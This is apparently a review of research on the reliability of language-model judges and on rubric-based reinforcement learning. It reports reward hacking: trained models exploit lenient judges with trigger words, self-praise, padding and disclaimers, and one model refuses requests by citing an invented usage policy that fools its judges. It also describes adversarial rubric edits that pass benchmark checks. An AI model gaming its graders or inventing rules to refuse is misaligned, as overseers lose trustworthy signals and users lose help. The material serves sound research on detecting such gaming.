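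The ranking also changed with the policy. Under a second policy, built from ASSEBench's own risk categories, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the small judges to the largest, at 6.1%. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66. A score therefore applies to a judge with a particular policy, so an evaluator who uses a different policy needs to measure it again.

The Judge Card, a reporting template, is more useful than the single number. It lists each component separately, along with the policy, model version, date, settings, number of reruns and any unreadable replies. The date matters because hosted models change. When Weng and colleagues repeated the original test later, DeepSeek scored 0.48 instead of 0.28.

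### Two ways of asking the same question

Many judge prompts are only a sentence long, with no exceptions to move around. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether wording also affects verdicts for these short prompts. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also gave each judge each instruction twice in identical form. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between identical repeats.

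| Task | Reply | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Is a statement true? | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which response is better? | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | −0.034 |

On the coherence task, rewording changed about 18 more ratings per hundred than repetition did. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave similarly, only the first two effects clearly exceeded 0.02, the level Bellibatlu and colleagues consider practically important.

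Most of the coherence ratings that changed moved by one point. When the researchers merged ratings of 1 to 3 into one category and 4 and 5 into another, the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. Yes-or-no verdicts should therefore change less often. Some of that stability may be superficial, because a judge's confidence can fall without changing its answer.

Noise can also make a judge look insensitive to wording. If rewording moves a judge's chance of answering yes on some item from $p$ to $q$, the expected change in agreement is

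$$-(p-q)^2.$$

If rewording moves a judge's chance of giving a particular verdict from 100% to 0%, the measured effect is 1.0, but a move from 70% to 30% gives only 0.16. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software that handled items in batches of fifty, instead of calling the model directly. On coherence, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured effect of rewording, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge had become less reliable in both respects. For this reason, the researchers don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

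The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment.

### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense because its design had produced some of the disagreement. One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer NO if the response was accurate, while the other instructions called for YES. A judge that answered both correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. Every judge had nearly the same flip rate on pairs that combined the two kinds of instruction, which pointed to a fault in the test. The current version uses only instructions in which a given answer always means the same thing.

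The old version also always placed the correct answer first, so a judge that replied "A" every time looked perfectly consistent.

Hua and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from crude scoring. Both Bellibatlu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues summarise this argument. One such scoring method accepts only an exact match, so a model that replies "The answer is B" instead of "B" appears to have changed its answer. Another ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge score the answers instead, results varied less from prompt to prompt.

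This is a good reason to doubt some older claims about prompt sensitivity, but it mostly concerns the models under test. Using a judge to fix the problem assumes that the judge's own verdicts don't depend much on the wording of its prompt.

A judge's measured sensitivity to rewording also depends on how unreadable replies are scored. Gemini's excess flip rate rises from 7.6% to 26.6% if Weng and colleagues count its unreadable replies as flips. JudgeSense counts unreadable replies as disagreements, but they made up less than 1% of any judge's replies on the coherence task, so they can't explain the largest effect, which appeared on that task.

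### Edits that pass the benchmark and change the standard

People who edit a rubric usually check the new version against human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that an edit can pass this check and still make the judge much worse outside that benchmark. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

Write $A_{\text{bench}}(R)$ and $A_{\text{target}}(R)$ for the judge's agreement with human labels under rubric $R$, on the benchmark and on the material where the evaluator will actually use the judge. An edit from $R$ to $R'$ causes drift if

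$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau$ is the smallest drop that counts as drift.

The researchers searched for such edits deliberately. A judge based on Qwen3-14B chose the better of two responses, and a second model repeatedly revised the rubric to correct examples presented as the judge's mistakes. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target examples were actually correct verdicts. The researchers kept only revisions that matched or beat the original rubric on a benchmark sample, then selected the one that did worst on a target sample.

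In the most extreme case, where the judge had to choose the safer response, the edit raised its benchmark accuracy from 68.6% to 70.6% but cut its target accuracy from 82.6% to 54.7%, a loss of 27.9 percentage points. Guessing would score about 50%. The same edited rubric also cut the target accuracy of two other judges by about 19 and 22 points.

The original rubric credits a response that sets safety boundaries and, where relevant, "redirects toward safer alternatives or high-level information". Under the edited rubric, the safest response to a harmful request is a simple refusal, and any elaboration is less safe, even an explanation of why the request is wrong. Suppose someone asks how to get into a colleague's email. One reply just refuses. Another refuses, explains that this is illegal and suggests asking the IT department. The second reply is better under the original rubric but worse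 under the edited one.

This edit changes the standard, so a judge that follows its instructions should change its verdicts. The failure is in the validation, because the benchmark didn't detect the change. Reading the rubrics might not have revealed it either, since human reviewers who compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which tended to prefer the edited ones.

Ordinary editing probably does less harm. When the researchers refined the rubric only to improve benchmark performance, target accuracy rose by 2.4 points in this case and fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three others. These figures may overstate accidental drift, because they still selected the candidate rubric that did worst on the target sample.

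Standard safeguards helped unevenly. Requiring good results on a second benchmark reduced the largest loss on a helpfulness task from 9.5 to 4.3 points but did not change the 27.9-point loss. A majority vote among three different judges reduced that loss only to 25.7 points, because all three followed the same rubric. Drift can also spread through training. Models trained on the drifted judges' preferences usually lost to models trained with the original rubrics, and in the safety setting they tended to refuse harmless requests.

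### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the influence of wording by training a small classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without showing it the question or the answer. Most of the criteria came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. The classifier did better than chance, with scores above 0.8 on some measures, even after the researchers allowed for one verdict being more common than the other.

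This shows an association between wording and verdicts, but it doesn't show that the wording caused the verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers to a medical question probably advise seeing a doctor, while few give the exact starting dose of a drug. A classifier that learned this difference could predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this alternative explanation and say they haven't established a cause. Stronger evidence would come from rewording a criterion while keeping the answer fixed, or from showing that the criterion's text predicts the judge's errors relative to human labels.

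Two further experiments covered cases where the judge's verdict should change. In the first, a model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected pair of verdicts only 37.7% of the time. In the second, the answer stayed the same, but the criterion was rewritten to mean the opposite. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another.

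The judge is small and old by current standards, and the second experiment may count correct verdicts as errors. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "recommends against aspirin", so a judge that returns the same verdict for both can be right. The first experiment is stronger evidence, although some of the answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

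In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu also changed the answers and kept the rubrics fixed, on HealthBench and on WildBench, another test with open-ended answers. Negating sentences lowered scores sharply. Adding irrelevant material lowered them much less, and it often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences to lower a score by 25%. The smaller drop may not be a judging error, because a rubric with no criterion against padding gives the judge no reason to deduct points.

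## How a model in training exploits a rubric and its judge

Most of these experiments kept the answers fixed and changed the prompt, the rubric or the judge. In training, the rubric and the judge usually stay the same for hundreds of updates, while the model that writes the answers changes in whatever direction raises its score.

### The training loop

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge's rubric score serves as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a generalisation of training on exact checks, since comparing an answer with a known solution amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Training repeats four steps:

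1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Some randomness in its choice of words makes them differ.
2. The judge reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
3. A formula combines the verdicts into one score per answer.
4. A training algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

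A common algorithm for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). If $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future.

Suppose the model writes four summaries of the trial report. The rubric again gives +5 for the completions, +3 for the withdrawals and −2 for an unsupported claim. One judge applies it correctly, and the other infers the withdrawals from the completions.

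| Summary | Correct judge: score | Advantage | Inferring judge: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90 patients completed the trial and 30 withdrew." | 1.0 | +1.33 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| "90 patients completed the trial." | 0.7 | +0.57 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| "The trial enrolled 120 patients." | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.77 |
| "The trial was a success." | 0 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.21 |

Training favours the summary with both numbers under the correct judge, but under the inferring judge, mentioning the withdrawals doesn't raise the score, so training doesn't teach the model to mention them. This can happen without the model intending to cheat. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model saw only the user's question during training and never saw the rubric.

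### How an occasional error becomes a habit

Suppose a judge wrongly credits one answer in fifty because it contains a certain phrase. That answer scores above its group's average, so the update makes the phrase slightly more likely. Later answers contain the phrase more often, so the judge errs more often, and this can continue until every answer contains it. The judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate at the end. Random errors mostly slow training down. They don't build up in the same way because they aren't correlated with any feature the model could learn to produce.

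Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted errors in the checker and observed what small models learned. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model began writing imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A model can open with that word and still do the sum, but once almost every answer earns the full reward, the model has little left to learn from.

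Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less damage than wrongly crediting incorrect ones. When the checker rejected all correct answers written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The model still had to be correct to earn any reward, whereas wrongful credit rewards wrong answers.

Some wrongful credit also fades during training. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, triggers that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

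Training can also spread an error from one prompt to others, because a model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the answers that would earn a reward were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%, because training rewarded each wrong answer on one problem and discouraged it on the other 63. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.

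A judge that tends to give credit for content a response only implies probably does so on thousands of prompts, so its leniency resembles the shared wrong answer. But a model with about 100,000 parameters that learns times tables is very different from one that answers medical questions.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's rise in rubric score during training reflected real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written largely by language models. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings.

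A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not supply rewards. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were marking unmet criteria as met. Developers still use weak judges because they are much cheaper.

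The researchers tested the model on the same 300 prompts after every 25 updates. At each of these checkpoints, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to pass and asked what share of this new credit the panel rejected. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but failed it at the previous checkpoint. $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and $w_{ik}$ is its weight. Then

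$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}.$$

Suppose the model answers a question about a medicine, with these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main side effects | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Warns against alcohol | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
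| Explains why to take it with food | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Advises checking other medicines | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 12. Of these, the panel unanimously rejects only the alcohol warning, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The explanation about food doesn't count as exploitation because one panel judge accepts it. Under a majority vote it would count, and the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. The advice about other medicines is also wrongly credited, but it isn't counted because the training judge had already passed it.

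| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed nearly the same pattern under the weak medical judge, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. In science, the panel rejected most of the weak judge's new credit even at the first checkpoint, so training enlarged an existing problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also finds that some wrong answers are accepted at the start of training. It uses the term "reward hacking" only when acceptance rises while correctness falls.

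By that stricter definition, gaming in the weak medical run began only about halfway through. Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a reference reward, which applies the usual score formula to the panel's unanimous verdicts. It rose from 0.246 to 0.379 after 250 updates, then slipped to 0.360 by update 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers against separate rubrics, the model's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

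The model trained under the weak judge still finished well above its starting point on both measures. As far as rubric scores can measure, the main harm from the weak judge was that the model improved less than it could have.

### What the exploitation rate leaves out

The rate measures only new credit, so it can rise because genuine gains are running out, even if wrongful credit arrives no faster than before. A borderline criterion may also pass at one checkpoint, fail at the next and pass again, and each return counts as new credit. The growing gap between the training judge's score and the reference reward is better evidence that wrongful credit accumulated.

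The exploitation rate doesn't include wrongful rejections. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 6.8% of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. These rejections could have steered the model away from good content or towards phrasing that the judge recognises. A judge could also reduce exploitation by becoming so strict that it hardly credits anything new, which would leave the model little to learn from.

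Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds, because a criterion counts as exploited only when all three panel judges reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if these unanimous rejections are nearly always right. To check the judges, they compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts who had graded other models' answers, using about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight.

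| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so there is no particular reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when the two disagree. The strong judge's rates of 15% to 28% may reflect disagreement between equally good graders as much as exploitation, which makes them weak evidence that gaming continues under a strong judge. The evidence of gaming under the weak judge is stronger, because that judge agreed less with the experts and the decline on HealthBench was measured by a different judge using different rubrics.

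The panel's unanimity is also less impressive than it looks, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows or contradicts, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

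$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The sample included many items on which people disagree, and the models are older than those in the panel. Peng and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of recent judges on research reports, so the panel may be more reliable than Kohli's figures suggest.

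The panel can miss exploitation if the model learns to fool the panel's members too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a judge that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B. The Llama model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge meant to expose such tricks, gave these answers high scores, and so did GPT-4.1 on another benchmark. Both judges gave overall scores without checking a list of criteria, so the trick might not work against a detailed rubric. But GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong judge in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, so agreement between it and a panel of other models doesn't prove that an answer is good.

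### Three ways of earning undeserved credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these into three types, each with two subtypes. The examples below are invented replies about medicines.

| Type | Subtype | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion (36.0%) | A required part is missing | 32.9% | The criterion asks for the dose and how often to take it, and the reply gives only the dose. |
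| | Too few items | 3.1% | The criterion asks for three side effects, and the reply names two. |
| Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%) | The judge infers the claim | 17.9% | The criterion asks for a warning against alcohol, and the reply says to avoid straining the liver. |
| | A reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | The criterion asks why the patient should finish the course, and the reply says only to finish it. |
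| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | The criterion asks for a statement that the drug raises blood pressure, and the reply says it can affect blood pressure. |
| | A related concept replaces the right one | 8.3% | The criterion asks about drowsiness, and the reply mentions dizziness. |

The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between subjects or during training. This model wrote more text of the kinds that lenient judges had credited from the start, and apparently didn't settle on a single trick as the model that discovered "python" did.

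Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable proportions as a sign of general limits in rubric checking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this interpretation doesn't explain what causes the judges' weaknesses, and studies those weaknesses by planting biases in judges.

The sorting method makes the stability less convincing. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge "was fooled", and a smaller model then assigned each sentence to a category. This wording leaves out the possibility that the panel was too strict, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel. The categories also overlap. For example, a reply that says to finish the course but doesn't explain why fits both the category for missing reasons and the one for meeting only half of a two-part criterion.

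Inferred content is the most doubtful category because the grading prompt, which the training judges and the panel shared, has no rule for implied content. A judge that credits an inference may not be breaking any rule, whereas one that accepts half of a compound criterion breaks the prompt's rule on missing parts.

The purpose of the criterion determines whether such an inference is an error. The patient needs to see the warning against alcohol, but a reply that recommends rehydration salts arguably meets the criterion "recognises that the patient may be dehydrated" without using the word. Under the default prompt from Rao and Callison-Burch, which accepts "logical implications", a judge could correctly pass some of the cases counted here as exploitation.

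The category also includes claims that the judge credited only because they seemed plausible, which no sensible prompt would allow. Mahmoud and colleagues don't separate these claims from sound inferences. But even if every inferred-content case were legitimate, the weak medical judge's rate would still have risen from roughly 32% to 53%, so the main result doesn't depend on whether those cases are legitimate.

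### A stopping signal that needs no panel

It is expensive to have three frontier models check every criterion throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities. They add the rubric to the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then measure how likely the model finds each of these answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

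$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\right).$$

The gap is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. At $\Delta=-0.4$, removing the rubric makes each token about two thirds as likely on average, since $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67$. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. If the gap stops shrinking while the training judge's score keeps rising, the extra score probably comes from the judge's errors.

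In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the reference reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Under the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave up at most 0.13 percentage points of reference reward across the three model sizes, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's score gave up 0.45 to 1.81 points.

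The savings are modest, and two curves that rise and then flatten tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. A closing gap also shows only that the model writes more as it would if given the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will close while the answers get worse.

### Gaming a rubric that the judge applies correctly

A model can also exploit what a rubric leaves out, without fooling the judge. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The two models were the base model (before training) and the final model from the medical run with the strong judge.

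With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. The paper's table of counts, which excludes ties, gives 86% and 82%. On 304 of the 432 prompts in that table, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

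| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

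Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward what an answer includes far more than what it avoids. Presence-based criteria require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while absence-based criteria require it to leave out things such as false statements or invented details. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model in training met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

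The imbalance makes sense, because an author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might mislead or go off topic. Yes-or-no criteria add another weakness, since they penalize a fault only once. Under the trial rubric, a summary that gives both numbers and invents one cause scores 0.8, and ten more inventions would not lower that score.

Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly varied with the number of criteria met. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test this explanation. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance in training could explain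 part of the results.

The "rubric-free" judges still had a prompt that defined five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard differed from the rubric and penalized exactly what the trained model had learned to do. Many patients would probably share it, but the 78.4% figure depends on it. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench prompts, where judges without a rubric preferred the base model in about 57% of the decided cases.

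Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the training with another judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their trained model beat its base model in only 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical test and 22.1% on HealthBench, which confirms that the effect doesn't depend on one training judge. The result is less useful as a check on the grading, because they used the same base model, source of rubrics and rubric-free prompt. They describe the standard rubric reward as recall without precision, because it measures how much of the desired content is present but not how much of the answer is correct and necessary.

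### Missing criteria or the way they add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to adding up the criteria. In its medical runs, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

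When a rubric adds up points, a model that fails to recommend emergency care can regain the lost points by mentioning easier items. When the researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only the scoring. When each group of related criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the trained model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. When the judge gave one score for the whole list, the model scored 36.7. Limiting answer length barely helped, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the damage.

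These changes recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost points, which is good evidence that adding up criteria contributes to the problem. Most of the loss remained, and missing criteria could account for some of it. In the same set of edits, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the answer's score, because no criterion forbade it. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, and the two causes can easily operate together.

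The reversal doesn't occur in every subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare trained and untrained models without a rubric:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and, by a smaller margin, in dialogue. In science, they reached almost opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Judges without a rubric can therefore show that a rubric score is suspect, but they can't always settle which model is better.

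## Detecting and reducing rubric gaming in training

When a rubric score rises during training, it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of other judges to estimate how much does not, but those judges also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward and observing the model as it learns to exploit it.

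The training environment, called CHERRL, has two judges. One scores each answer against the rubric in the usual way. The other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, set to 0.5 in the main runs. An answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric and praises itself therefore earns as much as one that scores 0.9 and doesn't. The model in training receives only the total, while the researchers record both parts.

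CHERRL calls the rubric score "clean", but a model still assigns it. Qwen3.5-27B serves as both judges, so any bias it already had remains in the clean score, and CHERRL isolates only the planted bias.

### When gaming begins

The researchers planted four biases, one per run. Lexical bias rewards particular words, format bias rewards a set layout, tone bias rewards blessings and warm closing remarks, and self-praise bias rewards an answer's claims about its own quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, giving eight settings.

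They date the start of gaming to the first step at which two measures each pass a threshold: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Since any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
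| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No gaming | | |
| HealthBench | Format | No gaming | | |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to occur in good answers or bad ones. Call an answer successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Among the answers from the first 60 steps, let $p$ be the share of successful ones that have the feature, and $q$ the share of unsuccessful ones that have it. Then

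$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}.$$

If 20% of the successful answers and 32% of the unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.53. A ratio near or above 1 means good answers have the feature at least about as often as bad ones, so ordinary progress on the task does not suppress it. When the ratio is low, the feature appears mostly in poor answers, whose lower clean scores offset part of the bonus.

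Within each task, the model found the biases in order of their ratios, highest first, which fits this explanation. But this comparison covers only three runs per task, and the ratio doesn't account for how often the feature occurs. The researchers suspect that rarity explains the two runs without gaming. It could also explain why the model took so long to find self-praise.

Once gaming began, the feature spread quickly in every run except the one with format bias. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time. Changing the bonus made little difference to how fast the layout spread. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. A more capable model might not have this difficulty producing the layout.

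Gaming also reduced the ability that training should have improved. The researchers tested the VerInstruct models on IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a reply follows instructions, and the other models on HealthBench.

| Model | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
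| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests, although it started last. All three gaming models did worse on IFBench than the untrained model, a result that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A general benchmark such as Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, could have hidden the loss. The VerInstruct model with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 there, and the one without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features.

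### Finding gaming in a training log

Outside such an experiment, a developer has no clean score. The CHERRL researchers therefore built an agent that reads only the steps, prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, all of which an ordinary training log could contain. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps, and narrows down when it took hold.

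The better version of the agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, detected gaming in all six runs that had it. Its estimate of when gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where gaming emerged gradually and the estimate still fell inside the range in the table. On the other five runs, the average error was under 8 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average when it used the same Qwen model and by about 45 with Claude Sonnet or Opus. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing them, missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores didn't help.

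The agent cost about five cents per run, a small fraction of the cost of training. Its explanations were less reliable than its timing. In the tone run, for example, it reported padding with commentary.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that all six logs contained gaming. The researchers didn't give the agent the two runs without gaming, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The planted features are also easy to see in the text, but much of the undeserved credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found came from vague or incomplete answers, which might be harder to spot.

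### Criteria against self-praise and filler

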